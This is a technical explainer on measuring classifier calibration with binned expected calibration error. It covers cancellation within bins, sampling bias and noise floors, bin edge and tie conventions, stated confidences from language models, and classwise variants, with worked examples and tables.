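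Bins can hide calibration error even when it varies smoothly, without sudden jumps. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives an example for forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as temperature. Such forecasts are calibrated if the outcomes fall evenly across the forecasts' percentiles. In the example, the density of outcomes rises and falls in a smooth wave, with 50 cycles between the lowest percentile and the highest, and the total calibration error is 0.127. Ten equal bins would each cover five full cycles, and 50 bins would each cover one. In both cases the crests and troughs within each bin would cancel, so the binned error would be zero.

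### An experiment from 2019

Kumar and colleagues also looked for hidden error in a real network. They took VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, which named the right class for 64.3% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. They split the 50,000 validation images into three parts:

- With 20,000 images they recalibrated the network's confidence by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the original confidences to the outcomes.
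- With 5,000 they set the edges of equal-mass bins.
- With the remaining 25,000 they measured the binned L2 error for different numbers of bins, and drew 1,000 bootstrap resamples (random redraws of the same images) to get 90% confidence intervals.

The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins, a statistically significant rise. The L1 error on ImageNet rose in the same way, for both equal-mass and equal-width bins. On CIFAR-10, a smaller and easier set of photographs in ten classes, the L2 error also rose, but the L1 results were inconclusive. The CIFAR-10 network was right 93.1% of the time, so there was less miscalibration to find, and Kumar and colleagues had only 8,000 images to measure it with.

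They concluded that earlier papers had reported errors below the real ones. The inequality predicts a difference in this direction, but it assumes unlimited data, and their equal-mass bins were not always subdivisions of one another. A bootstrap interval shows how much a figure would vary between samples, but not whether sampling bias has inflated it, and that bias grows as bins narrow. The doubling is therefore probably part noise and part real error that wider bins had hidden, so "at least twice as high" is too firm. Roelofs and colleagues later showed by simulation that binned ECE on finite samples can be above or below the true error, and in 2026 Berta and colleagues described overestimation as its usual fault.

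### Do real networks oscillate like this?

In the constructed examples, the true frequency changes sharply over a tiny range of confidence. If it changes more gradually in real networks, bins of ordinary width may hide very little calibration error.

Suppose the gap r is smooth, so that changing the confidence by some amount changes r by at most L times that amount. If a bin contains gaps of both signs, none of them can be larger in magnitude than L times the bin's width, because r must cross zero within the bin. Binning therefore hides at most L times the width of the widest bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) has this term in its error bound for binned ECE.

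The bound is informative only when L is small. Roelofs and colleagues illustrate overconfidence with a network whose true frequency at confidence c is c². Its L is 1, so fifteen equal-width bins could hide at most 0.067 of the L1 error. They actually hide none, because c² never exceeds c and so the errors all have the same sign. In the 450/550 example, the gap swings from −0.52 to +0.42 over a distance of 0.06, so L is about 16. For the two-point predictor with δ = 0.001, L is about 500.

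L itself has to be assumed, however, because no finite sample can rule out rapid swings, as Lee and colleagues proved.

Roelofs and colleagues give a reason to expect a related property, that the true frequency never falls as confidence rises. Their argument uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of true cases that the classifier catches against the share of false cases that it flags by mistake, as the threshold for saying "yes" is lowered. The slope at a given threshold reflects how common true cases are, relative to false ones, at that confidence. In the limit of infinite data, a model that maximizes likelihood, as most neural classifiers are trained to do, should have a curve whose slope steadily decreases as the threshold falls. True cases then become steadily rarer as confidence falls, so the calibration curve is monotone. On this view, dips in a reliability diagram come from small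 samples or from differences between training and test data. They also use this monotonicity to choose the number of bins.

The argument describes an ideal that a real network only approximates. Even if it held exactly, errors could still cancel within a bin. Monotonicity rules out Kumar and colleagues' construction, where the frequency goes up and down, but the 450/550 classifier is monotone, with accuracy 0 at 0.52 and 1 at 0.58, and so is the two-point predictor. A single steep rise through the diagonal is enough for cancellation, and if most predictions lie near that rise, one equal-width bin can hide nearly all of the error.

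Equal-mass bins limit how much error can be hidden when the calibration curve is monotone. A bin hides error only if it contains gaps of both signs, and then no gap can exceed the curve's rise within the bin plus the bin's width. Across all bins, the rises sum to at most 1, and so do the widths. Each of the B bins holds 1/B of the predictions, so together they can hide at most 2/B. With fifteen bins this bound is about 0.13, which is weak when the errors being measured are a few hundredths.

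Roelofs and colleagues fitted simple curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and found that data simulated from those curves gave nearly the same binned ECE as the real data. This is limited evidence that the real calibration curves don't oscillate, because every curve they considered was monotone by design and comparing binned ECE values cannot detect oscillations that the bins average away.

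Chidambaram and colleagues computed binned ECE with 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 bins for three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for a wider range of designs on ImageNet. ECE barely changed with the number of bins, and it stayed close to the values from a measure that adds random noise to the model's outputs to smooth out jumps. They suggest that noise in the data and in training keeps real models away from the pathological cases, though they say their evaluation is far from comprehensive.

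The single bin in that result measures only the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If a hundred bins measure hardly any more error than one, nearly all the errors must have the same sign, at least when averaged over bins a hundredth wide. A hundred bins would still miss any finer pattern.

This may also explain why Kumar and colleagues saw measured error climb and Chidambaram and colleagues did not. Chidambaram and colleagues tested networks as released, while Kumar and colleagues first applied Platt scaling, which pulls average confidence close to accuracy. After that correction, any remaining miscalibration must be a nearly equal mix of overconfidence in some places and underconfidence in others, which can cancel within a wide bin. The L2 norm adds to the difference because binning can reduce it even when the gaps have the same sign. If this is right, wide bins hide little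 error in a plainly overconfident network and the most error in the same network after recalibration. Part of the measured improvement from recalibration would then be real, and part would come from cancellation.

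## How do narrow bins report calibration error that is not there?

Narrow bins leave less room for errors to cancel, but each one holds fewer outcomes. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.9, the most likely result is nine correct answers, but that happens only 39% of the time. All ten are correct 35% of the time, which makes the observed frequency 1.0 and the gap between confidence and frequency 0.1. Averaged over all possible results, the gap is 0.07, although the true calibration error is zero.

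This overestimation is called *sampling bias*. Unlike cancellation, it shrinks as the test set grows, as long as the number of bins does not grow in proportion.

### Why chance deviations add up

Binned ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between frequency and mean confidence in each bin, so a calibrated classifier scores zero only if the two match exactly in every bin, which almost never happens. If the gaps kept their signs, those due to chance would tend to cancel across bins, and their sum would average to zero over many test sets.

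The estimated gap scatters on both sides of zero, and taking the absolute value folds the negative gaps onto the positive side. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) call this "folding" in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. They study smooth calibration curves for medical risk models, but the same thing happens in a bin.

Berta and colleagues treat the bias as a kind of overfitting. Taking the absolute value of a gap means multiplying it by +1 or −1, whichever makes the result positive. In binned ECE, the same outcomes determine both this sign and the size of the gap. If the signs came from one half of the test set and the gaps from the other, a calibrated classifier's chance deviations would average to zero.

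### How large the bias is

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes n predictions, all with confidence close to p, and we sort them into B equal-mass bins. Each bin holds n/B cases. The number of correct answers in a bin follows a binomial distribution, so the observed frequency has mean p and standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n/B}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{n}}$$

With enough cases in the bin, the frequency is approximately normal. A normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. The expected gap is the same in every bin, so it is also the expected score:

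$$\mathbb{E}[\text{binned ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{n}}$$

This is the *noise floor*, the average calibration error measured for a perfectly calibrated classifier. The table compares the formula with the exact binomial average for p = 0.9.

| Cases (n) | Bins (B) | Cases per bin | Formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 | about 667 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 15 | about 67 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
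| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 0.107 | 0.118 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.239 | 0.180 |

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will usually show some calibration error, because the accuracy measured in each bin varies by chance. Narrower bins increase this error only because they hold fewer cases, and halving it takes four times as many cases per bin. With 15 equally filled bins and a true accuracy of 0.9 in each, reducing the expected error to 0.01 takes about 8,600 cases in total.

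The normal approximation fails when a bin is likely to contain few right answers or few wrong ones. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), which derives the same approximation, gives the usual rule of thumb that a bin should have at least five expected successes and five expected failures. That means at least 50 cases per bin at a confidence of 0.9, and 500 at 0.99. With fewer cases, the formula can be too high or too low, as the last three rows show. The exact binomial sum is then safer, and a computer evaluates it instantly for small bins.

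Real predictions are not all close to one value, and equal-width bins hold unequal numbers of them. The more general version in the same paper adds up the bins' separate contributions:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{binned ECE}] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sqrt{n_b\,p_b(1-p_b)}$$

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and p_b is the confidence at its centre. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1, so the floor differs between models, as Kumar and colleagues warned.

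The twenty made-up scans gave a binned ECE of 0.03 with two bins and 0.14 with five. A perfectly calibrated network that made the same twenty predictions would score about 0.10 on average with two bins and 0.16 with five, so the measured 0.14 is not evidence of miscalibration.

### One case per bin

If we keep narrowing the bins, each prediction eventually has a bin to itself, like the photograph with a confidence of 0.8137, and binned ECE becomes the average of |confidence − outcome|. For a calibrated classifier with a confidence of 0.9, the difference is 0.1 nine times out of ten and 0.9 the remaining time:

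$$0.9\times 0.1 + 0.1\times 0.9 = 0.18$$

In general it is 2p(1 − p), whatever the number of cases.

With one case per bin, an overconfident classifier can even score better than a calibrated one. If a classifier is right 90% of the time but always has a confidence of 1.0, its true calibration error is 0.10. Its one-case-per-bin score is also 0.10, because the difference between confidence and outcome is 0 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. That is lower than the calibrated classifier's score.

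### When the classifier really is miscalibrated

Sampling bias is not a fixed amount on top of the true error. If the true gap in a bin is large compared with σ, the estimated gap almost always has the right sign, and there is nothing to fold. Sadatsafavi and colleagues use the mean of the *folded normal distribution*, which is the distribution of a normal variable's absolute value. For a true gap e, the average measured gap is

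$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-e^2/2\sigma^2} + e\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{e}{\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function (and the e raised to a power is the usual constant 2.718…). With e = 0, this reduces to the noise floor.

The next table applies it to a classifier that is right 90% of the time in each of 15 equal-mass bins and whose confidence is off by the same amount in the same direction everywhere.

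| True gap | Average binned ECE, n = 1,000 | Average binned ECE, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The bias hardly matters for a badly miscalibrated classifier, but with 1,000 cases, a classifier that is off by 0.01 gets nearly the same score as a perfectly calibrated one. Subtracting the score that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get does not give the true error either. With 1,000 cases and a true gap of 0.02, the remainder would be about 0.004.

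Sadatsafavi and colleagues show the same pattern in data from 40,830 heart-attack patients in the GUSTO-I trial. They fitted two logistic regressions to predict death within 30 days, one on 8,830 patients and one on 500 of them. They measured both models' calibration error on random samples from the other 32,000 patients, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. Their measure, the smooth counterpart of L1 binned ECE, is the average absolute gap between a smooth calibration curve and the diagonal.

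| Test patients | Model fitted on 8,830 | Model fitted on 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0194 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0170 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0164 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0159 |

The models did not change with the size of the test sample, so each column trends downward because sampling bias shrinks as the sample grows. On 500 patients, the better model's score of 0.0130 is barely above the noise floor of 0.0120. The worse model's score is about 1.5 times the better model's on 500 patients and 3.6 times on 32,000, so the small sample hides most of the difference. The smooth curve did not remove the bias either. These models are simple regressions, not neural networks, but folding depends only on the scatter of the estimated gaps.

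Narrowing the bins can raise measured calibration error even when the test set stays the same. The network in *Mixed neural posterior estimation* infers the hidden settings of a simulated queue, including how many servers are working at each of two stations. On 1,000 test cases, going from 5 bins to 50 raised its binned ECE for the server counts from 0.025 to 0.059, while the noise floor rose from 0.019 to 0.056. Nearly all of the increase in ECE was therefore noise. At every number of bins tried, the score stayed within the range that would contain 95% of a perfectly calibrated network's scores.

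### Simulations where the true error is known

On real data nobody knows the true calibration error, so nobody can see directly how far binned ECE is from it. Roelofs and colleagues got around this by building artificial classifiers that resemble real ones. They started from the outputs of ten networks, which came from four families of designs and had learned to classify CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. For each network they took these steps:

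1. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve on the interval from 0 to 1, to the network's confidences in its top answers.
2. They fitted several simple rising curves for the probability of being correct at each confidence, and kept the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity.
3. They calculated the true calibration error that these two curves imply.
4. They drew confidences from the beta distribution and outcomes from the calibration curve, and computed binned ECE on this simulated test set.
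5. They repeated the draw 1,000 times. The average binned ECE minus the true error is the bias.

The artificial classifiers' average binned ECE differed from that of the real networks they were modeled on by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. The measurement of bias is still valid, because the simulation compares each artificial classifier's measured error with its own true error, but the exact figures may not apply to the original networks.

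Roelofs and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated classifiers by keeping a realistic distribution of confidences and setting the probability of being correct equal to the confidence. In one test, they used the confidences of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and ran a million simulations, with 200 cases and 15 bins in each. The scores were systematically well above zero, and the fitted distribution implies an average of roughly 0.07.

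That figure is for the L2 version of the error, which they use throughout. Sampling bias is easier to calculate there, because the average squared gap in a bin is simply the true squared gap plus σ². *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* works out the total for a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, with B equal-width bins:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{L2 binned ECE})^2\big] = \frac{B}{6n}\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{B}\Big)^{n}\right)$$

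The 6 appears because p(1 − p) averages 1/6 over the interval. The factor in brackets accounts for empty bins and is usually close to 1. For 15 bins, the square root gives an L2 noise floor of about 0.11 with 200 cases and 0.022 with 5,000. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues similarly found that even with 5,000 cases, binned ECE can be off by 2 percentage points for a perfectly calibrated model.

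They also varied the true error and found that the bias grows as the true error shrinks. This happens because the square of the score is roughly the sum of the squares of the true error and the floor. With 200 cases and a floor of 0.11, a true error of 0.20 gives a score of about 0.23, a bias of 0.03, while a true error of 0.05 gives a score of about 0.12, a bias of 0.07. As a classifier's calibration improves, noise makes up a larger share of its score. With 200 cases, a measured error of 12% could mean a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

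By the same arithmetic, noise could account for much of the increase in Kumar and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, where finer bins at least doubled the L2 error. At that network's accuracy, p(1 − p) can average at most 0.23, so with 25,000 test images the noise floor is at most 0.012 with 15 bins and at most 0.030 with 100.

### How much data it takes to detect miscalibration

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a positive calibration error score, so it is useful to compare a model's score with the scores that perfectly calibrated classifiers get. Roelofs and colleagues built a test on this comparison. They spread the confidences evenly from 0 to 1, allowed the test to wrongly flag 5% of perfectly calibrated models, and counted how often it missed models with various true calibration errors.

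Detecting a true calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the test was reliable only for errors above 10%. These limits applied both to binned ECE with equal-width bins and to the proposed method, which chooses the number of bins from the data and missed fewer miscalibrated models.

The noise floor explains the second limit. With 500 cases and 15 bins, about one perfectly calibrated classifier in twenty would have an L2 score above 0.09, so the test cannot flag a lower score without producing more false alarms than it allows. The limits would shift for a network with most of its confidences near 1, where outcomes vary less, so they are only a guide to the scale of the problem.

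A bootstrap interval does not correct the upward bias, because taking absolute values inflates the resampled scores too. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that the interval never includes zero, even for a calibrated model.

### Subgroups and small language-model tests

The bias is most harmful when comparing groups of different sizes. Suppose an auditor checks a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences around 0.9 on 10,000 people from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority group, using 15 equal-mass bins for each. The expected scores are 0.009 for the majority and 0.029 for the minority. The classifier appears to be about three times as badly calibrated for the minority only because the test set contains fewer of them.

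Such imbalances occur in practice. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite a comparison in which the largest racial or ethnic group was more than ten times the size of the smallest. They also note that small groups are often scarce in the training data, which is a good reason to suspect that predictions for them really are worse. Raw scores cannot distinguish worse predictions from bias in the scores themselves, so the bias can raise a false concern or lead people to dismiss a legitimate one.

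*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), an audit of deepfake detectors, found statistically significant calibration gaps between subgroups in a preliminary version. With a corrected estimator, each subgroup's measured error fell by a factor of two to four, and the 95% interval for every gap included zero. The main problem was the handling of tied scores in equal-mass bins rather than ordinary sampling bias, and it was also worst in small subgroups. The corrected result does not show that the detectors treat the groups equally, because the test set contained only 70 identities, too few to detect gaps of the size that might remain.

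The same problem affects language model tests with few questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 200 questions with confidences around 0.7. With ten equal-mass bins, its expected binned ECE is 0.08. Splitting the test into four subjects of 50 questions each, still with ten bins, raises the expected ECE to 0.17 for each subject. A table of ECE by subject would then appear to show serious miscalibration in every subject, and any differences between subjects would be due to chance.

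*A Ranking Approach* reports an experiment of this kind with four older language models of the BERT family, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The test sets ranged from 100 to 10,000 reviews, with 100 random draws at each size. The reference was an estimate from 50,000 reviews, corrected for sampling bias. With n/20 bins for n reviews, or about 20 reviews per bin on average, binned ECE was too high at every size. Larger test sets did not help because the number of bins grew in proportion to the number of reviews.

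Some training methods add a penalty for miscalibration and compute it on even smaller samples, in batches of 128 examples. On a batch that size, binned ECE with 15 bins would average about 0.08 for a calibrated classifier with confidences around 0.9. Roelofs and colleagues call training on naive estimates of calibration error "potentially flawed" when batches have fewer than roughly 1,000 examples.

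## Does it matter where the bin boundaries fall?

Measured calibration error can change with the bin boundaries even when the predictions and the number of bins stay the same. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked the language model GPT-5.2 to state its confidence in its answers to 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For the same answers and stated confidences, binned ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins.

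### Fifteen bins that work like one or two

A confident network puts most of its predictions into the top equal-width bin. Nixon and colleagues write that with 10 to 20 bins, one or two typically contribute most of the ECE. Roelofs and colleagues illustrate the spread of confidences with a beta distribution whose parameters are 2.8 and 0.05. In that distribution, 93% of predictions are above 14/15, so they fall in the top one of fifteen equal-width bins.

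Binned ECE then mostly measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in the top bin. That bin groups predictions at 94% confidence with predictions at 99.9%, although a calibrated classifier would be wrong sixty times as often at 94%.

When a classifier chooses among K classes, its largest probability is at least 1/K, so equal-width bins entirely below 1/K are always empty. With two classes, the confidence in the top answer is never below 0.5, which leaves seven of fifteen bins empty. Similarly, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-mass bins because very few confidences fall below 0.25 on four-way multiple-choice questions.

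Equal-mass bins spread the data evenly, but they become very wide where predictions are rare. On the same beta curve, the lowest of fifteen equal-mass bins runs from 0 to about 0.93, so a prediction of 0.5 would share a bin with a prediction of 0.9. Nixon and colleagues, who recommend equal-mass bins, list this as a weakness. They suggest that in sparse regions it may be better to compare only predictions that are close together, even though dropping the others makes the estimate noisier. Using many more equal-mass bins would also narrow the wide ones, but add noise in every bin.

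Where predictions crowd together, the edges of equal-mass bins can nearly coincide, which *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) mentions as a source of numerical problems. Half of the beta curve's predictions lie within a millionth of 1. About 45% are so close to 1 that single precision would round them to exactly 1, and no choice of edges could then separate them.

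### Which kind of bin is more accurate?

Roelofs and colleagues provide the best evidence for equal-mass bins, using artificial classifiers whose true calibration error is known. With 15 bins and the L2 version of the error, equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins on simulated versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This held for plain binned ECE and two corrected versions.

Roelofs and colleagues attribute the difference to the crowding of confidences. As the test set grows, a few predictions land in the lower equal-width bins, but too few for a good estimate. The advantage of equal-mass bins was smaller on ImageNet, where the confidences were less crowded. However, the simulated calibration curves were all simple and smooth, so a wide bin in a sparse region was unlikely to hide miscalibration. The experiment therefore does not test the weakness that Nixon and colleagues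 describe.

On real predictions, neither kind of bin consistently gives a higher calibration error. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares them on 1,065 items, using the Laya model's confidences as published and after two corrections. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a fitted number, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases from confidences to outcomes. The table shows these results beside Dai and Wang's, all with ten bins.

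| Predictions | Equal-width | Equal-mass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, stated confidence | 0.082 | 0.051 | Dai and Wang |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, stated confidence | 0.115 | 0.078 | Dai and Wang |
| Laya, as published | 0.143 | 0.141 | *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* |
| Laya, isotonic regression | 0.108 | 0.105 | *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* |
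| Laya, temperature scaling | 0.073 | 0.091 | *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* |

Equal-width and equal-mass bins give almost the same calibration error for Laya's published confidences. However, temperature scaling reduced the error by 49% when measured with equal-width bins and by 35% with equal-mass bins.

A model tuned with one kind of bin has an advantage when the evaluation uses the same kind. Nixon and colleagues chose the temperature of an ImageNet network by minimizing various calibration measures, then scored the results with ordinary equal-width ECE. The average ECE was 0.032 when the minimized measure used equal-width bins and 0.048 when it used equal-mass bins.

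### Stated confidences pile up on a few values

A network's computed probabilities rarely repeat, except very close to 0 and 1, but language models usually repeat values when they state their confidence as a number. Dai and Wang asked six models for an integer from 0 to 100. Each model used 15 to 28 distinct values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 41% of the questions.

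A bin edge near 0.90 or 0.95 therefore determines where much of the data goes. Dai and Wang write that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but their table shows a larger change, from 0.082 with 10 bins to 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, a rise of 24%. An increase from 10 to 20 bins is expected because every bin is split in half. The new edge at 0.95 matters most because it cuts through the values the model uses most often.

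A made-up example shows how much depends on these edges. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states only four different confidences.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Observed frequency | Frequency minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 285 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 1.00 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

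With ten equal-width bins, 0.90 is a bin edge, and 300 answers have exactly that confidence. If each bin includes its upper edge, those answers share a bin with the ones at 0.85. Both groups are underconfident, so no error cancels, and binned ECE is 0.06. If each bin includes its lower edge, the answers at 0.90 share a bin with the overconfident ones at 0.95 and 1.00. Much of the error then cancels, and binned ECE is 0.03.

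Fifteen equal-width bins avoid the problem here because their edges are at multiples of 1/15, so the only inner edges that are also multiples of 0.05 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The measured calibration error is 0.06 whether each bin includes its lower or upper edge.

### Which end of a bin is closed

Papers and software differ in which bin they assign a value that falls on a boundary, and many papers do not mention their convention. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) states that its bins exclude the lower end and include the upper. A confidence of exactly 0 then belongs to no bin, which is harmless for top answers but would matter for the probabilities of unlikely classes. The documentation for PyHealth's *[core] calibration*, a library for health data, also puts edge values in the lower bin. Its example has one bin from 0 to 0.5 inclusive and another for everything above 0.5.

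The rule for scores that lie exactly on a bin edge can change between versions of the same program. Debian's *calibration.py*, a packaged copy of code from the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, puts these scores in the lower bin. An older copy did the same for equal-width bins, because it stretched the scale by a hundred-millionth, which moved each inner edge just above its round value. For equal-mass bins, it put them in the upper bin.

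That change could cut a measured error by two-thirds. With two equal-mass bins, the edge for the 1,000 answers is the median, 0.95, and 400 answers have exactly that confidence. The older rule groups them with the answers at 1.00, which gives a binned ECE of 0.06. The newer rule groups them with the answers at 0.85 and 0.90, where the errors cancel completely, so only the answers at 1.00 contribute and binned ECE is 0.02.

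Even a clear convention can fail because computers store most decimals inexactly. Three times 0.1 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. In *for BinaryCalibrationError the n_bins needs to be 1 less than actual*, torchmetrics user mshergad reported a mismatch that turned out to have this kind of cause. On twelve predictions, torchmetrics gave an ECE of 0.473 with 99 bins and 0.418 with 100, while another library gave 0.473 with both. With 100 bins, every edge is a multiple of 0.01, and so was every prediction. Torchmetrics stored the edges less precisely than the predictions, and the difference in scores is exactly what results if 0.33 and 0.34 fall into the same bin. One of those predictions was right and the other wrong, so their errors would partly cancel. The maintainers have since fixed the fault.

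### Equal-mass bins and tied predictions

Ten equal-mass bins for 1,000 answers should hold 100 each, but about 408 of GPT-5.2's answers had a stated confidence of 95. A program must either split those answers among several bins or accept bins of unequal size.

The scikit-learn code keeps tied predictions in the same bin. It places the edges at percentiles of the predictions, and when many predictions are equal, several percentiles coincide. The code drops the empty bins between them. On the four-value example, requesting ten equal-mass bins produces four, one for each value. According to the scikit-learn documentation, *calibration_curve* may return fewer bins than the user requested.

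Other programs sort the predictions by confidence and cut the list into bins of equal size, so tied predictions can fall in different bins. The result can then depend on the order of the tied predictions. If that order is random, the ties in different bins differ only by chance. But the order can be related to the outcomes, as when a test file lists easy questions first, or when code sorts pairs of confidence and outcome and so puts the wrong answers first among ties.

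Suppose 400 answers all have a confidence of 0.95 and 380 are correct, so they are perfectly calibrated. If the 20 wrong answers come first in the list and the program cuts it into four equal bins, the frequency of correct answers is 0.80 in the first bin and 1 in the others. The gaps are 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, so binned ECE is 0.075. Splitting tied answers in this way also raises binned ECE from 0.06 to 0.10 in the four-value example. Similar mishandling of ties was the main cause of the spurious subgroup gaps in the audit of deepfake detectors.

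When predictions repeat this often, the simplest solution is to make one group for each distinct value. This keeps tied predictions together without requiring a choice of bin edges. Errors at different confidences cannot cancel, so no other grouping that keeps ties together can give a higher measured calibration error. One would score a weather forecaster who announces only multiples of 10% in the same way.

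Accuracy estimates for rare confidence values are still noisy. GPT-5.2 used 23 distinct values on MMLU, and the three most common covered 83% of its answers, which leaves an average of about eight answers for each of the other 20. If those rarer values are around 0.7, chance alone would add about 0.02 to the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model. The three common values would add only about 0.01, although they cover five times as many answers.

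Dai and Wang also asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20. The difference between equal-width and equal-mass ECE shrank from 0.031 to 0.006 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.037 to 0.007 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. They attribute this to confidences spreading more evenly across the bins. The edge problem remains, because each answer converts to a multiple of 0.05 and so lies exactly on an edge when there are 20 equal-width bins.

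### Scores that cover every class

Top-label ECE ignores all but the largest probability. Nixon and colleagues propose *Static Calibration Error* (SCE), which bins the probabilities for each class separately and averages over the K classes:

$$\text{SCE}=\frac{E_1+E_2+\dots+E_K}{K},\qquad E_k=\sum_{b}\big|\,\text{freq}_{bk}-\text{conf}_{bk}\,\big|\,\frac{n_{bk}}{n}$$

Here E_k is the binned error for class k, n_bk is the number of cases whose probability for class k falls in bin b, and freq_bk is the fraction of those cases that belong to class k. *RCProb* (2026) uses the same formula under the name classwise ECE. Nixon and colleagues' *Adaptive Calibration Error* (ACE) replaces the equal-width bins with equal-mass ones.

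With many classes, these scores are tiny. For each class, E_k cannot exceed the class's average probability plus its frequency. The average probabilities add up to 1 across classes, and so do the frequencies, so SCE cannot exceed 2/K. This limit is 0.2 with ten classes and 0.002 with a thousand, so an SCE of 0.001 would be excellent with ten classes but terrible with a thousand.

Scores are small because nearly all the probabilities and their errors are close to zero. Equal-mass bins make this more obvious because most bins then contain tiny probabilities. *Thresholded Adaptive Calibration Error* (TACE) therefore applies ACE only to probabilities above a cut-off, such as 0.01 or 0.001.

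The choice between those two values can change the result tenfold. Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes gives every image the same set of probabilities: 0.90 for one class, 0.005 for each of nineteen others, and 0.005 divided among the other 980. The favourite is correct 80% of the time, each of the nineteen 1% of the time, and the other 980 together 1% of the time. Each class is the favourite equally often. The table groups identical predictions, so binning has no effect, and averages the gaps over the probabilities that remain.

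| Cut-off | Probabilities kept per image | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.0098 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 |

With a cut-off of 0.01, only the prediction for the most probable class remains, and the score equals top-label calibration error. A cut-off can also leave only a narrow range of probabilities to examine. When Nixon and colleagues applied one to the training set of MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, the lowest equal-mass bin often began at 0.99 or higher.

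Scoring each class separately also leaves fewer cases per bin. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated two networks by replacing each confidence with the observed frequency in its bin. On CIFAR-10, the ECE for top answers was 0.007 when they pooled the classes and 0.021 when they measured each class separately. On ImageNet, it was 0.015 pooled and 0.181 by class. Part of the increase is probably real, because an overconfident class and an underconfident one can cancel when pooled. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, and sampling bias alone came to 0.17 in the earlier example of a 50-question test. Most of the 0.181 could therefore be sampling bias.

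### Weighting bins by their data or equally

Binned ECE weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the predictions. Some researchers instead take the plain average of the gaps, which they call *Average Calibration Error*. This is also abbreviated ACE, so "ACE" in a table may refer to either this measure or Nixon and colleagues' adaptive one. Huang and colleagues point out that the plain average equals ECE when bins have equal mass, since every bin then has the same weight. They therefore assume by default that ACE is computed with equal-width bins.

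In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) report both ECE and the plain average over bins for networks that label every point of an image, for example to mark the tumour in a brain scan. They include the plain average because a few crowded bins can dominate ECE. In their tests, ECE changed only marginally between 20 and 50 bins. However, the plain average gives a bin with a handful of points as much weight as a bin with millions, and changing the edges changes which bins are nearly empty. Because the plain average can be unstable for single images, they pooled the points from many images before computing it.

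ECE and the plain average of the bin gaps can differ greatly for a confident classifier. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 predictions fall in the top bin, with a gap of 0.01, and four other bins hold 25 predictions each, with gaps of 0.20. ECE is 0.012 and the plain average is 0.162. Much of the plain average may be noise, because a perfectly calibrated bin of 25 predictions near 0.5 would have an average gap of 0.08.

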